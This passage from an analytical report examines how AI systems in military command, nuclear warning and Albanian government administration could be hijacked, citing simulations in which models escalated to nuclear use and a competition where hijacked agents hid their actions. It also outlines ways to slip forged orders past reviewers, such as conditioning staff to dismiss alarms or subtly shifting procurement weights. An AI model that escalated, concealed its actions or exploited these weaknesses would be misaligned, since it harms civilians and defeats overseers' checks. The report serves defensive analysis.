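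An attacker who controls only the software cannot load ammunition or move a drone out of a hangar, so drones in storage are fairly safe. Armed drones waiting for a command are vulnerable, and they come closest to the server scenario of 2018, in which an attacker uses one break-in to turn many weapons on the wrong people.

A hijacker could also attack the radio link instead of the command software. In 2009 American officials confirmed that militants in Iraq had intercepted unencrypted video from US drones, though they had not gained control of the aircraft. In 2012 researchers from the University of Texas at Austin pushed a small civilian drone off course by sending it false satellite navigation signals. Neither case involved hijacking an AI system, and the Texas result does not directly apply to military drones, which can use encrypted navigation signals and control links.

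Most drones fall or drift off course if they lose contact with the operator, so armies want drones that can continue alone. An enemy could not stop such a drone by jamming its radio, or take it over through a live link, but its owner might also be unable to call it back. In that case, a hijacker who entered a false target before launch would only have to deceive people until the drone took off.

It is unclear how much autonomy armies have given their weapons. CSIS's researchers write that nobody has fielded a drone with complete onboard autonomy and that Russia has come closest, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that human operators directed the drone to the station and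 that its software then chose what to hit, apparently the propane tanks.

The Pentagon is preparing for weapons that need fewer people. Its revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, covers future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine contrasts these with current practice, in which a human initiates the action. It also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be consistent with the doctrine, because the Pentagon was describing current systems, not possible future ones.

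A hijacker's task would be considerably easier if a person only monitored attacks instead of having to start them. The hijacker would no longer need to persuade anyone to act, and would succeed unless someone intervened in time.

Hegseth wants a new four-star headquarters for drones and other uncrewed systems, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the officials planning it aim for a first working version by 1 October 2027. The Army has ordered faster work on autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, which it wants to field by the 2028 financial year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If a single headquarters led the services to buy the same control software, the trade-off would be the same as with the Emirates'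 single gateway for agents.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains the main American rules on autonomous weapons. It does not ban them, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much judgment is appropriate.

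Several of its rules are relevant to hijacking. Designers must include cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause. Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input. Operators need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. Once the weapon is in service, the department must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests of its resistance to interference.

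In the more explicit 2012 version, the Department of Defense required weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 text drops that phrase and refers instead to interference by unauthorised parties. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticises the deletion, noting that the United States has repeatedly objected to the word "control" in international meetings.

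The practical difference for hijacking is probably small. The 2023 directive defines "failure" to include enemy cyberattacks, false signals and infiltration of the supply chain, and it requires designers to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failure. It defines minimising as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but gives no figure for what is acceptable.

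Senior officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before full development and before use in the field. Some defensive systems are exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), so outsiders cannot easily judge how well the review works.

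The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not itself a weapon. It would therefore not cover ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned program for agents that attack enemy networks, and it may not cover software that recommends targets to a commander. Help Net Security reports that experts fear agents like ECHOTRIBBLE's could pass through civilian networks, such as a water company's, on the way to a target.

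Researchers at CSIS propose closing part of this gap by treating any software that can select and attack targets without an operator as an autonomous weapon, even if it runs on a server and directs other machines. They mainly want the United States to adopt autonomy faster, but their argument also makes sense for security, because a program that may assign targets to hundreds of drones should be reviewed at least as strictly as a single drone.

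On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum also requires it to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and that no company or adversary can disable or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to do this "through contractual clauses or other means". The other means matter more for preventing hijacking, because a contract may restrain a supplier but will not restrain a foreign intelligence service.

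The Pentagon seems to be weak at monitoring AI systems after they enter service. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The division that helps teach staff the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of 10 authorised posts by February. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, but a hijacking could easily go unnoticed in a system that nobody monitors.

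### The Army's warning about its own command network

The best public evidence of weak security in systems close to the use of force comes from the Army itself. Its Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders so they can share information and direct operations. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. Anduril said it had the system working in a field test only eight weeks later, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025).

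In a memo signed on 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a senior technology official in the Army, reported "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" in the prototype, as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, and added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. Mike Stone of Reuters, who saw the memo, also reported these lines. Chiulli concluded that an adversary might gain lasting access undetected, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

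Reuters reported that Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and that Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army said it had dealt with several of the problems. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, a summary of other outlets' reports, adds that Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said staff had fixed most of them within days or weeks, and that one application still needed work. Prototypes often have serious flaws, and finding them is one purpose of testing. But the only public evidence of the repairs is statements from the Army and the companies.

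The memo describes what an intruder could have done and does not report a break-in. But if the prototype kept no record of users' actions, the Army could not have been confident that nobody had broken in. The flaws were ordinary ones, such as poor control over who could see which data, and a hijacker could have exploited them without deceiving a language model.

Soldiers used the system in a live exercise that September to fire 26 howitzer missions, loading and firing the guns themselves. An intruder who could alter data might have given them a false enemy position, but they would still have had to accept it and fire. With the autonomous artillery that the Army now wants, fewer people might have to accept a false position before the guns fired. In June 2026 the Army moved NGC2 beyond the prototype and chose Anduril to lead the shared data system, again with Palantir, according to Breaking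 Defense (2026).

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have the strictest checks that an order is genuine. Only the president can order the United States to use them. He identifies himself with a code from a card he carries. Officers in a command centre then send a short encoded message to the missile, submarine or bomber crews, who compare it with codes kept in a safe. To launch a land-based missile, two officers must turn their keys together, and normally a second crew at another site must do the same.

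Many nuclear weapons also have their own locks. From the early 1960s the United States fitted weapons in Europe with permissive action links, devices that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Several wrong codes in a row can disable the weapon. The United States added the locks partly because it feared that someone might seize weapons stored on allied territory. A soldier who believed a forged order still could not use such a weapon, because the forger could not give him the code.

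An attacker who controlled every language model on the Pentagon's networks would still lack these codes, unless someone had entered them into a system the models could read. The attacker would also have to deceive several crews who have practised refusing invalid messages. Using a forged order to fire an American nuclear weapon therefore looks far harder than using one to move a battalion.

Locks help only if people use them properly. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said the Air Force kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years so the lock would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Whoever is right, commanders who fear they could not fire in time have a reason to weaken such safeguards.

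Governments have also promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement provided for inspections.

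The American commitment was broader because it also covered the information used to make the decision. A country could keep the Biden–Xi promise even if a human president gave the order after an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles.

American policy is now less clear. Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security came with rules that forbade agencies to remove humans from those critical nuclear actions. The White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it provides for a classified annex, which may do so. Congress had separately declared in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on messages from command authorities. The rescission leaves outsiders with less information about American policy, but it does not show that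 anyone plans to automate a launch.

A hijacker's most promising target would therefore be the warning that reaches the president, rather than the order he gives. American warning centres compare data from satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, with data from radars, which track the missiles later. To fake an attack, the hijacker would have to falsify both sets of data, or corrupt a program that combines them and hide the original readings from the people on duty.

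## Would officials notice a false or erratic order?

An official reviewing orders would probably notice one that made no sense, such as an instruction to send tanks to an island without a harbour. The official would find it harder to tell whether a hijacker had caused it, because AI models also produce strange recommendations on their own. A competent hijacker would write a plausible order instead. Researchers have measured how well people catch a machine's accidental mistakes but know much less about how well people catch deliberate deception.

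### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the shootdowns partly to errors in the missile's automated identification system and partly to an established practice of defaulting to its automatic settings.

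People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Automation bias could lead a reviewer to approve a hijacker's forged order, and algorithm aversion could lead the reviewer to ignore a correct warning about it.

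Horowitz and Kahn tested how people used advice in a simple military task, surveying 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had a few seconds to judge from a plane's shape whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

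Participants with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. They changed their answers after its advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Participants also relied less on the AI if they had done well in practice rounds. However, changing an answer was often right, so these figures measure reliance more than error. The researchers didn't train anyone in AI, so the results don't show that a course would make an official more careful.

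### Tests on soldiers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the others did so in 9.0%. Those percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that wrong advice misled the cadets about 8% of the time and the others about 18%.

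They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would be strong algorithm aversion. This figure is doubtful. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their table lists 516 trials for the cadets. That is about the number of easy rounds in which cadets should have received AI advice, whether or not it contradicted them (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). The 45% therefore probably includes many trials in which participants were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

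Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested. Trusting a tested system more is sensible if the danger is an unreliable machine, but it helps less against a hijacker, because a hijacked system still has its good test record from before the attack.

A larger study tested a close copy of an AI system used in military targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to an abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, or distrust of the AI's advice, although many people had feared overreliance. The aversion was especially strong when a strike might cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced it and made people evaluate the advice more thoughtfully, but a hijacker who controlled the system could write the explanations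 too.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. The survey measured attitudes, so it cannot show whether the officers would spot a bad recommendation.

Soldiers in these experiments rejected some of the machine's suggestions. But the AI that advised the cadets was wrong about half the time, and a system in daily use would be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has approved a thousand good drafts may be less alert to the first bad one than a cadet was in a ten-round test.

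### Strange answers without a hijacker

AI models often contradict themselves even when nobody has tampered with them. An AI adviser might recommend talks with a hostile neighbour in the morning and a nuclear threat in the afternoon, although nothing has changed. A minister might reasonably suspect tampering and be wrong.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models change their answers to the same question about nuclear policy. The researchers, from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises that might escalate. They varied the country and wording and gave each version to eight models five times, with the possible answers in random order. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs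 but not in others.

Some models were much more consistent than others. Google's Gemini mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers on 13% of prompts, and the Chinese model DeepSeek did so on 42%. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy, and the researchers do not call it bias.

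This inconsistency could help a hijacker. Suppose he makes an AI adviser recommend a nuclear threat in 20% of similar crises instead of 10%. By the usual statistical standards, investigators would need about 200 answers from before the change and 200 from after it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The minister would normally see only one answer. Investigators could ask the AI the same question hundreds of times, but only if they already suspected something.

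### Models in simulated crises

Researchers have also had models play national leaders, and the models often escalated even though nobody had hijacked them. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight fictional countries interact for 14 simulated days. They tested five models, all long since replaced by newer ones, and used a single model to play all eight countries in each simulation. All five escalated, and a measure of escalation sometimes rose by more than half in one day.

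GPT-4 never launched a nuclear attack, and GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2% of its actions in a scenario that began peacefully. A version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7% of its actions, and one of its stated reasons was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept in a simplified world.

Two years later, much newer models used nuclear weapons more readily in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other, and against copies of themselves, in 21 games simulating crises between nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the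 eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. An official who had seen only the games without a deadline might think the model had been hijacked if they then saw it play with one, although only the scenario had changed.

Payne also built in accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, so the opposing model could not distinguish it from a deliberate attack. A hijacked order would look similar to a foreign government, since the action would be real but the leader would not have chosen it. Some models used their own accidents to appear more dangerous. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament happened because an accident pushed GPT-5.2 beyond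 the already extreme action it had chosen.

These games cannot show how often a real command would start a war. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", and the models played fictional countries competing to win. No staff officers could question a model's choice and no crews could refuse it, whereas an American deployment order passes through several offices. The games also had no human players for comparison.

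Test design strongly affects the results. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers about crises, though they recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Those figures are shares of answers, whereas Payne's 95% is the share of games with at least one nuclear strike on any turn. The two sides together made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one strike. Counting by game therefore explains part of the gap, and the rest probably comes from the models and from giving them an opponent to defeat. A recommendation to escalate is thus weak evidence of hijacking, but the games can't be used to estimate reliably how often a government should expect such a recommendation.

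### How often would an alarm be right?

Even good reviewers would mostly raise false alarms if forged orders were very rare. Suppose one order in 10,000 is forged, and reviewers flag 90% of forged orders and 2% of genuine ones. Among a million orders, they would flag 90 of the 100 forgeries and 19,998 of the 999,900 genuine orders. Only 90 of the 20,088 flagged orders, or about 0.45%, would be forgeries.

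If a share p of orders is forged, and reviewers flag a share d of the forged orders and a share f of the genuine ones, then the share of flagged orders that are forged is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

An office that handled 100 orders a week would get about two false alarms a week and a forged order about once in two years. By the time the forged order arrived, its staff would have investigated some 200 alarms and found nothing. They would reasonably expect that investigating another alarm would usually just delay a phone call and annoy a general, so they might flag the forged order but approve it anyway. An attacker could make staff dismiss alarms sooner by causing harmless irregularities for a few months beforehand.

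Grave orders, such as an order to move a brigade, are rare and get more scrutiny than routine ones, and officials can confirm them through a separate channel. Each of these facts helps officials notice a false or erratic order, but in a different way.

Grave orders are rare, so they set off fewer alarms. A headquarters that received 50 a year would have about one false alarm a year at the same 2% rate, and could investigate it properly. Rarity alone doesn't make an alarm more likely to be right, but a larger share of grave orders may be forged, because hijackers have more reason to forge them than trivial ones. However, reviewers get less practice with grave orders.

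Checking orders more closely can catch more forgeries, but it makes each alarm more believable only if it also reduces false alarms. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Share of orders forged | Forged orders flagged | Genuine orders flagged | Flagged orders that are forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 2% | 0.45% |
| Hijackers concentrate on grave orders | 1 in 100 | 90% | 2% | 31% |
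| Reviewers catch more forgeries | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 2% | 0.49% |
| Reviewers raise fewer false alarms | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| Reviewers become more suspicious of everything | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 10% | 0.1% |

Catching 99% of forgeries instead of 90% is worthwhile because only a tenth as many would get through. But if reviewers do this by suspecting every order, they will face about a thousand false alarms for each real forgery.

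### Confirming an order through a separate channel

A separate channel helps most because it lets officials check whether a flagged order is forged. An officer who doubts an order can telephone the general who supposedly gave it, using a number from a printed directory rather than from the message. Suppose these calls expose 95% of the forged orders that reviewers have flagged and wrongly reject one genuine order in 1,000. In the original example, almost all flagged orders are genuine, but about 81% of those that also failed the telephone check would be forgeries, which is high enough to be worth acting on.

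If officers call to confirm only flagged orders, the forgeries that reviewers miss will go through unconfirmed. Grave orders are rare enough that officers can confirm all of them. They should also read the details back. In the earlier example, a hijacked agent moved a battalion's assembly area from 40 kilometres to 4 kilometres from the border. If officers asked the general only whether he had ordered the deployment, he would truthfully say yes, and the call would not reveal the change.

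The arithmetic holds only if the two checks fail independently. They would not be independent if the hijacked system connected the call, imitated the general's voice or wrote the summary he consulted before answering. An attacker might also strike while the general was in the air, or cut the telephone lines first. Staff would need to have decided beforehand whether an unconfirmed order can wait.

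Officers have caught false warnings by checking them against the original evidence. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American missile-warning headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack, and fighter planes took off. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that they had detected nothing. Someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system. A minister would have to make the same check if a hijacked AI adviser told him an attack was under way. Officials who only called him back to confirm his order would not discover the deception, because he did give the order.

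### Accidental mistakes and deliberate deception

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, an officer at a Soviet warning centre, saw a satellite system report five American missiles. He correctly judged it a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the attack. The low number was a useful clue because the error was an accident, caused by sunlight on clouds. A hijacker trying to fool Petrov could have shown him hundreds of missiles. Petrov could still have noticed the lack of radar confirmation, unless the hijacker had also corrupted the radar.

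The experiments on automation bias have the same limitation. Horowitz and Kahn assigned wrong advice at random, so nobody timed it for when a participant was most tired or chose the lie he was most likely to believe. Kahn and colleagues also measured automation bias only in rounds where participants could check the advice against a picture of the plane. They excluded the harder rounds, in which one of the plane's identifying features was completely hidden, because participants could not verify the answer. A reviewer whose maps and intelligence summaries all came from a hijacked system would be more like a participant in those harder rounds.

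Hijacked agents concealed what they had done in thousands of the successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition. The cadets' 8% error rate with accidental bad advice therefore probably underestimates how often officers would miss a skilled deception that nobody checks independently. The competition did not measure how often a trained officer with time and other sources of information would detect the deception. Calling someone outside the hijacked system could make detection much more likely, but none of these experiments tested that either.

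## What harm could a hijacker do through civilian administration?

Civilian offices make far more decisions than armies do, and fewer people check each one. Someone who hijacked an AI system in one could stop its services, secretly bias its decisions towards a favoured party, or leave citizens unsure whether any decision was genuine. Albania is a useful case study. It has given an AI system called Diella the title of minister, it has suffered a serious cyberattack on its public services, and its prosecutors are investigating the former heads of the agency that runs Diella. There is no evidence that anyone has hijacked Diella itself.

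### What Diella may do, and what it has done

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians apply for birth certificates, permits and other documents. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built and runs it, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, made it a minister and announced that it would award all public tenders, which would become "100% free of corruption". The government gave no details about who would supervise it or what would stop people from manipulating it, as Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* pointed out at the time.

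Diella has no legal power to award anything. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees, which had made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), it found that Diella is a tool for processing procurement data, without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the court also held that using a tool cannot create or transfer public power, and that the official who holds the power remains accountable for anything done with AI.

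Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down. The majority decided that it lacked jurisdiction on the grounds the opposition had chosen, according to ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*. It did not declare the appointment constitutional.

In procurement, Diella may advise or draft, but an official has to decide. There is no public record of it doing either for a real tender. Reida Kashta, the head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that its staff had only just finished the technical specifications (El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, September 2026). Rama has said that the specifications run to 450 pages and that the World Bank has approved them, so building could begin (Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*).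 In March he set 2027 as the target for finishing the reform. He still describes procurement run entirely by AI as a complicated dream (24 Orë's *Rama*).

In practice, Diella helps people use the portal. By September 2025 it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to a government profile reproduced in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The portal's ordinary software produced the documents, but a seal that other offices accept without question would still be useful to a forger.

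### Sabotage of services

Intruders sabotaged Albania's government systems before Diella existed. On 15 July 2022 the government shut down e-Albania and other official websites after the intruders began encrypting and wiping files on its servers. It had closed most of its service counters that May and moved the services online, so many people had no other way to get them.

The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA attributed the attack to Iranian state hackers. They found that the hackers had got in about 14 months earlier, through a flaw in an internet-facing Microsoft SharePoint server, and had been copying official emails for much of that time. The apparent motive was that Albania shelters members of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group. Iran denied responsibility. Albania broke off diplomatic relations on 7 September, and within days a second attack hit the police system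 that records border crossings.

The damage was limited. Microsoft, which helped investigate, estimated that the attempted destruction affected less than 10% of the network, and Rama said that all the systems had come back without permanent loss of data. Sabotage is obvious, so repairs can start at once. The intruders' 14 months of access to the government's mail are more worrying than the outage, because in that time they might also have been able to change things without anyone noticing.

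A saboteur who hijacked an AI system could do something subtler than switch everything off. Since November 2026, an upgraded Diella has been able to fill in forms from spoken commands, starting with services for pensioners. A hijacker could make it enter a wrong account number in one form out of fifty. Staff would probably blame the first complaints on pensioners' own mistakes.

### Quiet steering

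In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) acted against an alleged criminal network at the top of AKSHI. A court put the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest and imposed measures on six other people (Tirana Times, 2025). By March the investigation covered 12 tenders, according to NOA's *SPAK vijon hetimet për tenderat e AKSHI-t* (2026).

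Prosecutors suspect the two officials of setting unlawful criteria that favoured certain companies. They accuse two businessmen of intimidating rival bidders into withdrawing their appeals, and of unlawfully depriving someone of liberty. Albeu's *VIDEO/ Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that prosecutors have seized assets worth €40 million, including a yacht, from five of the accused. In November 2026 Karçanaj was no longer under house arrest but still had to report to the prosecutors. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK* described the case as an investigation. These are allegations, and there is no public report of a conviction.

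The development of Diella is not among the suspect tenders, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. El País also reports no sign that anyone used the platform for wrongdoing. But in comments to the New York Times, reported in Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026), Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, asked whether Diella's makers could have set it up from the start to let dubious contracts through or to give the government unreliable data. A manager at AKSHI who did that would be hijacking the system, despite being entitled to run it.

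A hijacker could change who wins a contract with a very small alteration. Suppose an AI system scores two bids for a hospital's computers, giving 70% of the weight to price and 30% to the bidder's past performance. Company A scores 80 on price and 90 on performance, and company B scores 90 and 60. A wins by 83 points to 81. If a hijacker shifts the weights to 80% and 20%, B wins by 84 to 82. Either set of weights would look reasonable to an official who had not seen the published criteria.

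This would take a long time to detect statistically. If B has a one-in-five chance of winning each of 20 tenders under an honest system, it should win about four. A hijacker who raises that to six has increased B's wins by half, but an honest system would also give B six or more wins about one time in five. Investigators would need data from many more tenders, or would have to examine the weights.

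Albania's new procurement model, which Rama presented in November, will give hijackers another place to interfere. Diella will manage a virtual file on every business, so companies will no longer collect documents for each bid (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*). This should save them a lot of paperwork, but someone who inserted a false tax debt into a rival's file could get that rival excluded from every tender until somebody corrected the file, even if the software that ranked the bids was working perfectly.

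### How long a wrong decision can last

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how far faulty automated decisions can spread before a government stops them, even without a hijacker or a language model. From 2015, a program compared the earnings that welfare recipients had declared each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. It divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed that each recipient had earned that amount every fortnight.

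This is wrong for anyone with irregular work. A woman who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lived on benefits and truthfully declared no earnings in the second half, would appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight. The government would demand repayment unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than four years after the first trials. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. The government's own lawyers had doubted the method's legality in 2014, and in 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but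 the department did not appeal and kept using the method in other cases.

A hijacking could last at least as long as Robodebt, since the hijacker would try to avoid causing as many complaints as Robodebt did. But Robodebt lasted partly because ministers and senior officials defended it because it was supposed to save money, and few of them would defend a hijacking once they knew about it.

### How fast a false message acts

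On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an official alert that a ballistic missile was incoming, with the words "This is not a drill." An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. Although nobody had hijacked the system, the people who received the alert couldn't tell that it was false. People hid in bathrooms and rang their families to say goodbye.

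The agency's leaders knew within minutes that there was no missile, but they had no message ready for withdrawing an alert. Governor David Ige was slow to post a correction on Twitter because, he later said, he did not know his password. The correction reached people's phones 38 minutes after the warning.

A hijacker could time a false message so that even a correction issued within 38 minutes came too late. If a government assistant told voters in one district, an hour before the polls closed, that their polling station had moved, some could lose their chance to vote even if the correction was quick. Voters would also have to decide whether to believe the correction or the official message they had received first.

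### Doubt about every decision

Doubt about an AI minister can spread even if nobody hijacks it. In December 2025 the speaker of Russia's lower house, Vyacheslav Volodin, told a meeting attended by Vladimir Putin that an AI minister in a European Union country had been caught stealing. (Albania is not in the EU.) Holod reports that the story came from Newsbar, a Croatian satirical website. If a senior politician can mistake a joke for news, a real break-in at AKSHI could make many Albanians distrust every contract that Diella had helped to prepare, even if the intruder changed nothing.

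Using AI in government can also make it harder for voters to hold a government to account. Voters do that by working out who made a decision and removing that person if they dislike it. Suppose an AI system recommends an expensive bidder for a hospital contract, and the bidder wins. The minister may have wanted that result, AKSHI's staff may have arranged it, the model may have made a mistake, or a stranger may have hijacked it. If nobody can tell which happened, voters do not know whom to punish, and dismissing the minister may leave the hijacker in place.

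The Constitutional Court's ruling partly answers this objection. El País noted in September that nobody had named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The court has since placed responsibility with whichever official holds the legal power, so an official who signs a hijacked recommendation cannot pass the blame to the software. That gives officials a good reason to check recommendations before signing them. But voters still cannot learn from the ruling whether the official was corrupt, careless or deceived, and they might reasonably treat those cases differently.

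An official could also blame a hack that never happened. In May 2017 the website of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped working properly after the comedian John Oliver urged his viewers to send in comments on internet regulation. The FCC's chief information officer blamed deliberate attacks. In August 2018 the agency's inspector general reported that no attack had occurred, and that Oliver's viewers and the site's design had caused the trouble. The false explanation had lasted 15 months, even though outsiders had suspected the truth from the beginning.

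Such excuses can work on voters. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians regained some support by dismissing true written reports of a scandal as misinformation. Dismissing a video helped them much less. The experiments did not test claims of hacking, but a disputed tender is more like the written reports than the video, because the public sees only documents. Losing bidders could also claim that the system was hacked. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama plans a second procurement system, Gjoni, and expects a period in which losers will want to check every page.

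### Compared with human officials

Human officials also take bribes and believe lies. If SPAK's allegations are true, people at AKSHI rigged tenders without AI, and the public could not tell at the time which awards were genuine. An AI system that was occasionally hijacked might still produce fewer corrupt contracts than the offices it replaced. The fair comparison is with those offices, but Albania does not yet have figures for either the offices or the AI.

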